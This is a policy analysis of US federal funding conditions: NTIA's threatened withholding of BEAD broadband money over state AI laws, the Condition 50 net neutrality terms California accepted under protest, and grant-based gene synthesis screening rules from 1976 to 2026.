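In February 2026, NTIA's chief of staff, Brooke Donilon, said the agency was trying to narrow the definition of an onerous law. Days before the March deadline, NTIA postponed its guidance on the leftover money, StateScoop reported. According to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026), Commerce had not completed or publicly announced its list of laws or its rules on broadband funding by 24 April.

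Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a Senate subcommittee on 22 April that NTIA would finish the guidance within two months. At a House hearing on 30 June, NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, promised the guidance "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026).

On 3 September NTIA finally published a notice, but it mainly covered building more networks. States could seek money for unserved locations that the first round had missed, for example because of errors in the federal coverage maps. Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) quotes the notice as leaving other uses to "subsequent guidance". NTIA said the next day that this guidance would not come right away, according to Neenan's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026). At the end of September six senators, including two Republicans, wrote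 to Lutnick and Roth asking again for the guidance. A week later NTIA was still working out which locations qualified for the new round.

Sources conflict on whether the Commerce Department published its list of onerous state AI laws. AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* (2026) dates the list to 11 March 2026 and names Colorado's AI Act and SB 53 among the laws on it. This is probably wrong, because Axios found no published list six weeks later, and Commerce did not respond to its inquiry. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), published on 29 November, also mentions no Commerce list in its account of the year's main federal moves against state AI laws, though it describes the order, a White House framework for Congress and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement.

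Commerce therefore appears not to have published the list, and section 5(a) cannot exclude any state without it. News reports on the September notice also mention no AI condition. As far as the public record shows, no AI condition on BEAD money was in force in early December 2026. The amount states could lose may also be shrinking, because the order covers only non-deployment funds and NTIA now plans to spend part of them on building. States that gave up AI bills to protect their share are still waiting for permission to spend it.

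### Whether the condition would survive in court

If NTIA imposes an AI condition, states will mainly argue that Congress fixed their shares by formula and gave the agency no power to withhold them over an unrelated policy. Bullock found nothing in the BEAD statute that appears to grant that power. Lack of authority was also the first ground on which states won the transport-grant case.

The government could respond that a state has no right to the leftover money until NTIA approves a use for it. The formula determines each state's allotment, but NTIA approves how the state spends it, and the agency has withdrawn its approval of all non-deployment spending. But NTIA's power to judge whether a proposal is a good use of broadband money does not obviously extend to judging the state's AI laws.

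States would also argue that the condition fails the germaneness requirement from *Dole*. The order's drafters anticipated this argument. According to ISE Magazine's *New Executive Order Ties State AI Laws to BEAD Non-Deployment Funding*, Commerce's notice must explain how "a fragmented State regulatory landscape for AI threatens to undermine" both "BEAD-funded deployments" and the growth of AI applications that need fast networks.

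State AI laws could conceivably affect rural broadband through demand, but a law requiring a handful of large developers to publish safety plans would hardly affect whether a farm in Missouri signs up. People buy fast connections partly for the services they can use on them, so fewer households might subscribe if state laws held back AI applications, and a rural network with fewer subscribers is harder to keep in business. Bullock finds the claimed connection hard to take seriously. The drinking-age condition had a firmer link to its grant, since young people were driving across state borders to drink.

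The argument that the condition is coercive looks weaker. BEAD is a one-time award, unlike Medicaid, and the order does not affect the money for building networks. But states learned of the AI condition more than two years after NTIA announced their allotments, and a similar complaint about surprise helped them in the Medicaid case.

The BEAD statute also gives NTIA unusual protection from lawsuits. Section 1702(o) of Title 47 of the U.S. Code exempts its BEAD decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, so states would find it harder to argue, as they did against the transport department, that the agency had acted arbitrarily. In lawsuits brought under the BEAD statute, § 1702(n) requires courts to leave NTIA's decisions in place unless those decisions resulted from corruption, fraud or misconduct, so an honest mistake about the law would not be enough to overturn one.

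States might avoid the limits in § 1702(n) by arguing that NTIA had acted entirely outside the statute. Courts sometimes hold that such a claim does not arise "under" the statute and so is not subject to its limits, but Bullock calls this a narrow exception. A Spending Clause claim might also be exempt, because it rests on the Constitution. Bullock thinks states have a decent chance of winning overall, but warns that the prospect of waiting years for the money could still deter some of them from legislating on AI.

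NTIA could also face a procedural problem. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that NTIA should have sent the June 2025 notice to Congress. The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to submit new rules, which Congress can then vote to reject. Cooley's *GAO Opinion Complicates NTIA’s BEAD ‘Benefit of the Bargain’ Rule* (2025) connects this finding with the AI order. If NTIA set an AI condition through another policy notice, it would presumably have to send that notice to Congress too.

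A future president could revoke the order in a day, and Congress could block it. In January 2026 senators filed a bill to stop federal spending on carrying it out (Casper, 2026, *New Senate Bill Would Halt Federal Funding for Trump's AI Executive Order*). Congress could also override state laws directly, which would last longer than a funding condition. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from one Republican and one Democratic representative, would bar states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and the Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, now wants the bill to let stricter state laws stand.

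### Bills that legislators dropped

The condition affected what some legislatures did, even though NTIA never imposed it. The clearest evidence comes from Louisiana, where legislators had proposed nearly 20 AI bills for the 2026 session. Louisiana Illuminator's *Louisiana scraps some, but not all, AI proposals after Trump threats* (2026) found that six legislators from both parties were shelving seven of them by the end of March.

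Several Louisiana lawmakers said they dropped AI bills to protect the state's broadband money. Jay Luneau, a Democratic state senator, dropped a bill to limit the use of AI in health insurance decisions because it "could jeopardize some funding". Vincent Cox, a Republican state representative, withdrew two bills after the governor's office asked him to. One would have restricted AI copies of a person's voice or likeness, and the other would have required employers to disclose their use of AI. Cox said, "As much as I like the bill, rural Louisiana needs that broadband money."

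These legislators began filing their bills in February, two months after Trump signed the order, so the order alone had not deterred them. Cox said they "started to hear the grumblings" only after filing. By then the White House had spoken twice by phone with the state senate president about AI bills, and the senate president had also heard worries about the unintended consequences of limiting technology that health care and other industries already use. A conservative think tank close to the governor was also urging legislators to back off, so the money may not have been decisive in every case.

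In Missouri, Republican senator Joe Nicola proposed a bill that would always hold a person or organisation legally responsible for harm caused by an AI system. It stalled after rural Republicans warned that it could cost the state its $900 million in broadband funding. One of them read the whole executive order aloud in the chamber. Nicola replied that "an executive order is not law", but he told Quinn that the broadband money was the main source of opposition.

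Virginia's Democratic majority killed or set aside more than a dozen AI bills in 2026, partly over broadband money, according to Pluribus News. Cliff Hayes, who chairs the technology committee in the House of Delegates, had proposed a system for certifying trustworthy AI providers, but turned the bill into a study. In Radio IQ's *Trump EO impacts new artificial intelligence laws in Virginia* (2026), he explained that there was "$1.48 billion at stake". That was Virginia's entire BEAD allotment, but Trump's executive order threatened only the part left over, so Hayes was reacting to a larger threat than Trump had made.

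Uncertainty about what counted as onerous probably made legislators more cautious than they needed to be. The White House had said it would not target child protection, but the bills shelved in Louisiana included limits on how chatbots interact with children, and Virginia's legislature killed a similar bill.

States had some reason to yield to a threat that might never be carried out. Even a one-in-twenty chance of losing $900 million is an expected loss of $45 million. Shelving a bill costs the state budget nothing, although the sponsor loses the bill and the people it would have protected lose that protection.

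In other states, the administration got the outcome it wanted without any clear use of broadband money. In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed HB 286, which would have required developers of the most advanced models to publish safety and child-protection plans. It passed its committee unanimously. The White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), a single sentence, called the bill "unfixable" and did not mention broadband. The state House never held a final vote. In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis's AI proposals stalled in the state House, whose speaker preferred to let the federal government take the lead, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026).

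### Laws that states passed or kept

The states with the best-known AI safety laws went ahead with them despite the order. California's SB 53, passed before the order, took effect in January 2026. About a week after Trump signed the order, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, which requires large developers to disclose their risk assessments and safety plans.

Illinois is a better test because its legislators knew about the threat when they passed SB 315 in 2026. The law builds on those of California and New York and also requires independent auditors to check whether developers follow their own safety policies. It passed almost unanimously, with Republican votes, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July. Asked about Trump's threat, its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, told the Associated Press, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent". *Trump tried to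 block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (ABC News, 2026), which includes her comment, found no indication by mid-June that the administration had withheld money from any state.

Colorado weakened its AI Act in May 2026, when Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objected that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". But little evidence connects the change with broadband money. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were both challenging the old law in court, and Polis had criticised it long before the order.

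Pluribus News' *States keep passing AI laws despite Trump’s push to stop patchwork* cites a count of 109 AI laws enacted in 29 states by 1 July 2026, and concludes that Trump's campaign probably changed the kinds of bills that passed more than the number. Tech Policy Press (2026) reported a shift towards child safety, data centres and consumer protection. The order had listed child safety and data centres as areas federal law should leave to the states. But both would probably have attracted attention anyway, so the shift is only weak evidence that the threat steered legislators towards safer subjects.

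### Whether poorer rural states gave way first

During the 2025 debate, Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry predicted that small conservative states with tight budgets and many rural residents would need the BEAD money, while rich progressive states such as California and New York could do without it and keep enforcing their AI laws. Bullock quotes this prediction, and events in 2026 partly support it.

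| State | Majority in legislature | What happened | Broadband money as a stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana | Republican | Sponsors shelved seven bills | Yes |
| Missouri | Republican | AI liability bill stalled | Yes |
| Virginia | Democratic | Democrats killed or set aside over a dozen bills | Yes, in part |
| Utah | Republican | AI safety bill died | Not in the White House memo |
| Texas | Republican | Legislators defended an existing law | No retreat |
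| Colorado | Democratic | Legislature weakened an existing law | None reported |
| Illinois | Democratic | Legislature passed a safety law | No retreat |
| New York | Democratic | Governor signed a safety law | No retreat |
| California | Democratic | State kept its safety law | No retreat |

Louisiana and Missouri fit the prediction well, and so do California, New York and Illinois. Virginia, a fairly rich state with a Democratic legislature, does not. Texas, which is conservative and has a large rural population, does not fit either. It had passed one of the country's broadest AI laws, and the Texas Tribune reported that a bipartisan group of legislators defended the law even though the state had been allotted up to $3.3 billion.

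California, despite its wealth, has also given way over BEAD money, though on a bill about broadband rather than AI. In June 2025 an assemblywoman withdrew a bill requiring internet companies to offer a $15 plan because she feared the state could lose its $1.86 billion in BEAD funding (Broadband Breakfast, *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding*, 2026).

The effect of money is hard to separate from that of party. The Republican states that gave way had rural voters who wanted broadband, but their legislators also had reasons not to defy a Republican president, and Utah's legislators gave way after a memo that didn't mention money. Virginia is the best evidence that money itself mattered, because its Democrats had little reason to please Trump, though some may have welcomed an excuse to put off a difficult subject.

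Whether a state had already passed its law may have mattered as much as how rich it was. Louisiana, Missouri, Virginia and Utah all retreated from bills that had not yet passed. A sponsor or committee can drop such a bill quietly, while repealing a law takes a majority and a public vote. Colorado was the only state in the table that weakened an existing law, and it had other reasons to do so. A dropped bill can also come back, and Hayes has promised new AI legislation in Virginia for 2027, including rules on chatbots for young people.

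## Broadband money and California's net neutrality law

NTIA has attached a condition to its BEAD awards that is meant to remove state regulation, though it has not attached one on AI. A state that takes the money must agree not to enforce net neutrality or broadband price laws against the companies it pays to build networks. California, which has both kinds of law, accepted $1.42 billion on 2 November 2026 while insisting that its laws still applied.

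Net neutrality is the principle that an internet provider must treat all apps and websites alike, without blocking them, slowing them down or charging them for faster delivery. California passed its own net neutrality law after the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the national telecoms regulator, repealed the federal rules in 2017.

### The June 2025 notice and a withdrawn bill

BEAD's original 2022 rules leaned towards regulation. Providers could not cap customers' data on the networks BEAD paid for, and each state had to set a price for a low-cost plan. NTIA's restructuring notice of June 2025 ended both requirements and barred states from setting that price "explicitly or implicitly". NTIA reasoned that Congress had prohibited it from regulating broadband rates, and that the Biden administration had therefore acted improperly in making states set a price.

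The new policy soon affected a California bill. Assemblywoman Tasha Boerner withdrew her proposal for a compulsory $15 plan that month. In Ars Technica's *California backs down to Trump admin*, she described a call in which NTIA officials confirmed that "explicit or implicit rate regulation would disqualify a state". They also told her that providers could escape her law just by applying for BEAD money. The bill could therefore have cost California its BEAD money without binding the companies it was aimed at.

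NTIA guidance from that summer supports her account. Community Networks' *Affordability Law Whodunnit Gets Less Mysterious, But Murkiness Remains* quotes the guidance, in which NTIA said that a state could not require a specific price for the low-cost plan, even if state law demanded one, and that it would reject the spending plan of any state that did. But this rule concerned the plan that providers must offer under BEAD, while Boerner's bill covered providers across the state. Natalie Gonzalez, who directs the campaign group Digital Equity Los Angeles, read the rules as applying only to newly built networks and called the broader claim "scare tactics".

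Trade groups had also testified against the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast, so it might have failed anyway. But Boerner's account is first-hand and fits what NTIA later published, so the threat to the money was probably the immediate reason she gave up. Like the legislators in Louisiana, she gave up before NTIA had published a rule that clearly covered her bill.

NTIA then openly adopted the broad reading. In October 2025 its head, Arielle Roth, said that states taking BEAD money "must exempt BEAD providers throughout their state footprint" from price regulation and net neutrality, Broadband Breakfast reported.

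### Condition 50

NTIA (2025) made this Condition 50 of the programme's general terms, dated 18 November 2025. A state must commit not to enforce against a funded provider or its affiliates any law, regulation or contract term that regulates the "rates, terms, and conditions" of broadband service, or that imposes net neutrality or "other utility-style rules". The commitment applies everywhere the provider operates in the state, including areas that receive no BEAD funding. NTIA's guidance confirms that it also covers laws the state has not yet passed.

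The promise lasts while a provider builds its network and then for ten years after the year in which its grant closes. For a California project whose grant closed in 2030, the promise would last until the end of 2040, which matches the 14 years that the Stanford law professor Barbara van Schewick (2026) calculates in *California Is Being Asked to Give Up 14 Years of Broadband Protections*.

NTIA relies on a part of the BEAD statute that lets it issue guidance to ensure that projects go ahead in a "timely and effective manner". It argues that price and net neutrality rules deter investment and raise costs, and cites a study of OECD countries that found less investment in fibre where net neutrality rules applied. A provider weakened by such rules elsewhere in a state might then default on its BEAD projects. This worry is plausible for a small rural company, but much less so for Comcast or AT&T.

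NTIA also argues that states should not do what Congress forbade NTIA to do. The provision it cites says only that nothing in the statute authorises NTIA to regulate broadband rates, and it does not mention the states' powers.

Each state must copy the promise word for word into its contract with every provider, so that a provider can rely on it if the state tries to enforce a forbidden law. In May 2026 NTIA sent providers a memo, *BEAD Subgrantees* (2026), telling them not to sign a contract that left out or changed the clause, and to report any state that offered one to a federal official. Leaving out the clause would put both the provider's grant and the state's whole award at risk.

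This makes breaches easy to detect. The companies protected by the clause have a financial reason to watch for violations, and they can defend themselves without waiting for NTIA to act. The condition could also be unusually durable. If a future administration stopped requiring the clause in new contracts, providers that had already signed would probably keep their rights unless they agreed to give them up or a court struck the clause down.

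### What California stood to gain and lose

California was the last state to accept its BEAD money, according to *California accepts big broadband money from Trump* (Johnson, 2026). Most of the others had little to give up, because they had no net neutrality or broadband price law. Their acceptance therefore shows little about the condition's effect, though it does make it harder for them to pass such laws later. North Carolina's information technology department (NCDIT), for example, listed a "Prohibition on Utility-Style Rate Regulation" among the state's duties in its *DRAFT BEAD Grant Contract Agreement*.

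New York had more at stake because its Affordable Broadband Act (ABA) requires larger providers to offer low-income households a cheap plan. In May 2026, before signing its contracts, the state's broadband office said that all providers must follow the law, "including the ABA". The office declined to elaborate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA to BEAD Winners* (2026).

The federal government issued California's award on 31 August 2026. NTIA's *BEAD Final Proposal* (2026) puts the cost at $1.415 billion for 270,571 locations, which leaves $449 million of the state's allotment unspent. About 69% of the award would go to five national providers:

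| Provider | Share of the award |
|---|---|
| Comcast | $400 million |
| AT&T | $331 million |
| Verizon, including Frontier | $173 million |
| Amazon's satellite service | $55 million |
| SpaceX's Starlink | $22 million |

Van Schewick calculated that the condition would shield three of the four major home-internet providers and two of the three major mobile carriers, because it applies to each company throughout the state. California could no longer make Verizon offer the $20-a-month plan that the state required when it approved Verizon's purchase of Frontier in January. It also could not enforce a 2019 law against slowing down emergency workers' connections. The legislature passed that law after Verizon throttled firefighters during a huge wildfire and told them to buy a more expensive plan.

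Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns for an open internet, estimated that the terms could cost Californians up to $16 billion through 2040, more than 11 times the grant. That is an upper estimate from an opponent of the condition, but the cost could plausibly exceed the grant. About 5.8 million households qualify for Verizon's $20 plan, which saves customers up to $30 a month. If a tenth of them took the plan and saved the full amount, their savings would total about $209 million a year and exceed the $1.42 billion grant in under seven years. But Verizon might keep offering the plan voluntarily, and then the condition would cost these households nothing.

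Subscribers, rather than the state government, would pay most of this cost, and they would pay it gradually. Refusing the award, however, would immediately leave 270,000 homes and businesses without the promised connections. This helps explain why a governor might accept terms that look bad for the state as a whole.

### Acceptance under protest

Governor Gavin Newsom had until 1 November to decide whether to accept the money, according to *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026). Consumer groups urged him to refuse it. Van Schewick advised him to challenge Condition 50 in court before accepting, arguing that this could get California the money without the condition. The states that beat the transport department's immigration condition had also sued before they applied for their grants.

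Neenan (2026) reported in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* that California accepted the funding without suing. The California Public Utilities Commission, which runs BEAD for the state, sent its acceptance on 2 November with a letter disputing the terms. According to the Dispute Index's *California's BEAD award and the net neutrality condition* (2026), the commission wrote that it could not waive its duties under state law or bind other California authorities that enforce the law. It reserved the right to bring legal challenges, and said it would sign contracts with providers if and when the two sides resolved their disagreements and other conditions were met.

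According to *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026), the commission also called the terms vague, which could support a claim that California lacked clear notice of what it was agreeing to. The condition is certainly broad in referring to any law that "indirectly" regulates the terms of service, but it explicitly names net neutrality, so California could hardly claim surprise about that part. The required contract clause also weakens the claim that the commission cannot bind other authorities, because it covers "any agency, instrumentality, or subdivision" of the state.

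An NTIA spokesperson replied that the award's terms "constitute the entire agreement" between NTIA and the commission. Van Schewick thought the letter preserved California's legal arguments but did not change the terms.

The letter may have mattered more for delaying California's BEAD contracts. Condition 50 protects companies that hold BEAD grants from the state, and a company receives a grant only when the state signs a contract with it. While California holds back those contracts, it can argue that the promise does not yet protect anyone, but the companies cannot start spending the money. NTIA's guidance gives states six months from the approval date in the award notice to finish their contracts, which would give California until about the end of February 2027.

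Neither side appears to have taken the dispute to court by the start of December. Broadband Breakfast's *California Broadband*, a running list of the outlet's stories, included no lawsuit over Condition 50. It did include California's lawsuit against the FCC for overriding state rules on AT&T's old copper telephone lines, so the state was willing to sue the federal government over telecoms law.

If California signs the contracts and then enforces its net neutrality law, a provider could use the clause as a defence. NTIA could also try to end the award. The terms allow this when an award no longer serves "agency priorities", to the extent the law permits. California could respond that Congress never authorised Condition 50, but the BEAD statute limits court review, which would make that argument harder to bring.

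### Whether the restructuring notice took effect

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) gave opponents of the 2025 changes another argument on 16 December 2025, when it found that NTIA should have sent the June notice to Congress. The notice could not take effect until NTIA did so, according to the GAO opinion, printed in the Congressional Record (2025). Cooley explains that the notice counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act because it changed the rights and obligations of people outside the agency. For example, it required states to cancel preliminary awards and hold a new round of bidding.

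NTIA could fix this by submitting the notice late. Cooley expected the notice to survive because Trump could veto any attempt by Congress to reject it. Courts cannot enforce the Act's submission requirement, so a company that lost its award in the new bidding could cite the opinion as evidence that NTIA had acted irregularly, but would need other legal grounds to win. NTIA later approved the plans of all 56 states and territories.

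The GAO's opinion is more of a problem for some conditions than others. The ban on setting the price of the low-cost plan came directly from the June notice. Condition 50 came five months later, and NTIA based it on the BEAD statute, so it would not automatically lose force if the notice did. Opponents could argue that the November terms were also a rule, since they too placed new duties on every state, but the opinion covered only the notice.

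### What this suggests about an AI condition

NTIA could impose an AI condition in much the same way, by adding a clause to its terms for releasing the leftover money. Experience with Condition 50 suggests that most states would sign, and that some states with AI laws to protect would sign while denying that they had given anything up. A signature from California or New York would therefore be poor evidence that the state had stopped enforcing its AI laws.

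But NTIA would have less leverage under the AI order than under Condition 50, which applies to the money for building networks. The AI order covers only non-deployment funds, so California would risk at most the $449 million left over, and could refuse it without abandoning the 270,000 locations in its building plan.

The legal case would also be weaker for state AI laws. Net neutrality and price laws regulate the companies that build BEAD networks, so NTIA can at least argue that those laws affect whether projects succeed. State AI laws have much less to do with broadband, especially if the money at stake is for digital skills classes.

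An AI condition would also be harder to enforce. Broadband providers sign contracts with the state and can invoke the clause themselves. Most AI developers receive no BEAD money and would have no such contract, so NTIA would have to do more of the monitoring itself or find another way to give them enforceable rights. NTIA would also have to define an "onerous" AI law, whereas Condition 50 names the kinds of regulation it forbids. An AI condition would probably meet wider resistance, because many states have passed AI laws, while few had net neutrality laws to defend.

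## Research grants and gene synthesis screening

Research funders are better placed than a broadband agency to set safety conditions, because they pay for the risky work itself. The US government has attached safety conditions to biology funding since 1976. More recently it has tried to use grants to make companies check who buys synthetic DNA, under a policy that grew out of an executive order on AI. President Trump ordered a replacement nine days after the first version of this condition took effect, and the new version will not apply in full until October 2027.

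### The 1976 rules on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, producing recombinant DNA. Some worried that an altered microbe might escape and cause disease. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued the NIH Guidelines, which set out how laboratories must contain such experiments and who must approve them.

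An institution that takes NIH money for this research must set up a biosafety committee of at least five people, two of them with no other tie to the institution. The institution's duties cover all its recombinant DNA work, including privately funded projects. Like Condition 50 in the broadband programme, the Guidelines therefore also apply to work the government does not fund. If an institution breaks the rules on one project, NIH can suspend or end funding for that project and for other recombinant DNA research there, including other laboratories' work.

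Companies without NIH money did not have to follow the NIH Guidelines, but many did. Congress was considering bills to regulate the research, and firms hoped that good conduct would make a law look unnecessary. Following the accepted standard also gave a firm a better defence if an accident led to a lawsuit. A few cities, including Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the Guidelines binding on everyone within their limits. Elsewhere, NIH had no grant to take away from a private firm that ignored them. Congress never passed a general law requiring such firms to comply.

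The Guidelines have nevertheless lasted 50 years as an agency policy, without a statute of their own.

### Why DNA suppliers screen orders

Laboratories now buy much of their DNA from companies that make it to order from a sequence sent as text. Some laboratories make DNA on site with a benchtop synthesiser. Nearly all of this DNA is used for ordinary research, but in 2002 scientists made a working poliovirus from synthetic DNA, without a sample of the virus.

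AI may make misuse easier by helping to design dangerous sequences and guiding people with little training through laboratory work. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), notes that researchers have already used the AI model Evo 2 to design working viruses that infect bacteria. A design can do no physical harm until someone makes it, so DNA suppliers are a good place to intervene. Screening means comparing each order with known dangerous sequences and checking that the customer is real and has a legitimate use for the material.

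*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the idea of using grants to spread screening back to 2006, when a federal advisory board on biosecurity recommended tying research money to the use of suppliers that screen. The government instead chose voluntary guidance, which it issued in 2010, because it could update guidance easily and would not need a new regulatory office.

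Five years later, a report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research centre, found that voluntary compliance among suppliers was already widespread. It also concluded that a grant condition would give companies a strong incentive to comply, because federally funded researchers made up a large part of their market. A later estimate in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* puts federally funded organisations at roughly three-quarters of US customers for synthetic DNA.

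### The 2024 framework

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI turned the recommendation into policy. It directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write a screening framework and agencies to make it a condition of research grants. OSTP published the framework in April 2024 and revised it that September.

From 26 April 2025, researchers with federal life sciences funding were to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines only from suppliers that followed the framework. A supplier had to screen orders, verify customers who wanted sensitive sequences or machines, report suspicious requests, keep records and protect its data. The government was thus using its agreements with researchers to try to change how suppliers behaved.

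Suppliers qualified by declaring that they complied. Biden's order had directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, to write technical specifications, and the Department of Homeland Security to develop ways of testing suppliers. According to Epstein and colleagues, neither had done so when Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A supplier that made a false declaration therefore had little reason to expect to be caught.

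### The order to start again

Revoking Biden's order left the framework's standing in doubt but did not formally cancel it, and the April start date passed. On 5 May 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety of biological research, which gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The new order called for stronger enforcement and for a plan, including legislative proposals, to cover buyers without federal funding.

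The Trump administration objected to the framework's details more than to the funding condition itself. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended requiring every institution with federal research funding to use gene synthesis suppliers that screen orders and customers, with enforcement in place of voluntary declarations. Screening is unusual among Biden's AI policies in that Trump's officials wanted a stricter version of it.

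OSTP missed the August deadline by 15 months. The federal health department's page on the framework, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, told researchers only that agencies would revise or replace it. The framework also included a second, stricter stage, scheduled for October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Suppliers that wanted to prepare for this stage could not be sure it would take effect.

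### The November 2026 policy

The White House issued the replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, on 5 November 2026. Its main improvement is that NIST will set standards for screening services, test them, and run mock attacks to see whether suppliers catch dangerous orders. A benchtop machine may run only jobs that a verified screening service has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The health department will keep a public list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions.

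| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| How a supplier qualifies | Declares that it complies | Uses a screening service verified by NIST and meets other federal requirements |
| Who tests the screening | Nobody, because agencies never finished the planned tests | NIST, if it has the money |
| How long suppliers keep records | At least 3 years | At least 8 years |
| When it applies | From 26 April 2025, with a replacement ordered on 5 May | In stages, fully from October 2027 |

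An institution that violates the U.S. DNA screening policy for federal grantees can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. An institution that falsely promises to comply could also face a fraud case under the False Claims Act.

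This raises both factors in the expected penalty, *p* × *L*. A university has a lot to lose and pays little extra to buy from an approved supplier, so most universities will probably comply even if the chance of punishment is small. Suppliers are the weaker point because their incentive to screen well depends on how thoroughly NIST tests them, and the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding".

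*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays reactions that *Science* collected from American researchers. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the move from voluntary screening to verified screening, but doubted that NIST would get enough money for so much work in so little time. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought the policy would make misuse harder, though some of its key terms were vague and it would greatly increase the workload of institutions' biosafety staff.

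The screening condition should be easier to defend in court than an AI condition on broadband grants. It is closely tied to the grant's purpose because it concerns the safety of materials that researchers buy for the funded work. Agencies also have more discretion over research grants than over money that Congress divides by formula. A future president could still rewrite or withdraw the policy, as Trump did with Biden's. In *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the White House to seek a law that would give the funding condition a firmer legal basis.

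### Whether suppliers screen because of the condition

Most large suppliers screened orders before the funding condition existed. Several of the biggest formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening protocol. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that by 2024 major suppliers commonly screened, while smaller ones did so inconsistently.

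Several companies then published declarations that they followed the framework, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security compiled a list of them. Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework* opens by noting that federally funded researchers must buy from suppliers that comply, which suggests the company wanted to keep those customers. But a declaration does not show that a company changed its screening. For example, Eurofins Genomics' *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance* also told customers about the framework, but Eurofins owns Blue Heron, which was among the first companies to screen orders, about two decades earlier.

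The most direct evidence of an effect comes from a German supplier that IFP's researchers spoke to. It had started using a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. This is a single unnamed company, but the US government could not easily have regulated it. The consortium also updated its protocol in September 2024, partly to match the framework.

Nobody appears to have counted how many suppliers screened orders before and after the funding condition, but a 2025 study suggested that many had shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks. Critics disputed its methods, though IFP reports that several unpublished studies reached a similar general conclusion. IFP staff had a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome delivered to a shared office and were asked no questions.

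Some suppliers don't check their customers, partly because of the cost. Software for comparing sequences is free, but a person has to look into who the customer is. IFP cites a study that put the cost of this at $14.04 per customer, or $1.18 with help from AI. Even the higher figure is small, but a company that pays it gains almost nothing, because the benefit of preventing an attack goes to everyone. Margins in the industry are thin, and competitors that skip the checks can charge less.

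A grant condition rewards careful companies with access to federally funded customers. The size of that reward varies by country. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US buyers account for 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases. If federally funded customers make three-quarters of US purchases, the condition covers about 23% to 30% of the world market. The true share may be lower, since drug companies are among the biggest buyers and many pay for their own research.

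Mehta and Hopkins argue that US rules could nevertheless reduce the risk from about half of global orders, because foreign suppliers would have to screen orders to sell to Americans. That assumes a supplier would apply the same checks to all its customers. Many might, since one system is simpler to run than two, but the 2026 policy only encourages them to.

### Buyers without federal money

The grant condition directly applies to federally funded researchers, who are the least likely people to misuse DNA because they have employers, reputations and careers to protect. Someone planning an attack has no reason to apply for a grant, so the policy hinders them only if suppliers screen every customer. NTI points out that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening.

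*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that a quarter of US research on human pathogens is privately funded, so the exception for private work is not small. The NIH Guidelines left the same gap in 1976, but it matters more for synthesis screening. A private laboratory that ignored the Guidelines mainly endangered its own staff and neighbours, whereas any customer who finds a supplier that does not screen can order from it.

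The value of partial coverage is disputed. IFP and the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande modeled how an attacker would respond as more suppliers screened. Raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10% to 20% added almost no protection, but the benefit rose quickly once more than half screened, and IFP set a target of 80%. These figures depend on assumptions about how attackers behave, which can't be tested against real attacks because none have used synthetic DNA. If the model is roughly right, a US condition cannot provide enough coverage alone, because only about a quarter of the world's roughly 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA are American, while a third are Chinese.

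A grant condition also needs a public list of approved suppliers, so that researchers know where they may buy. IFP would rather avoid such lists, because screening deters people best when they cannot tell which suppliers screen. A law that bound every supplier in the country would not need a list.

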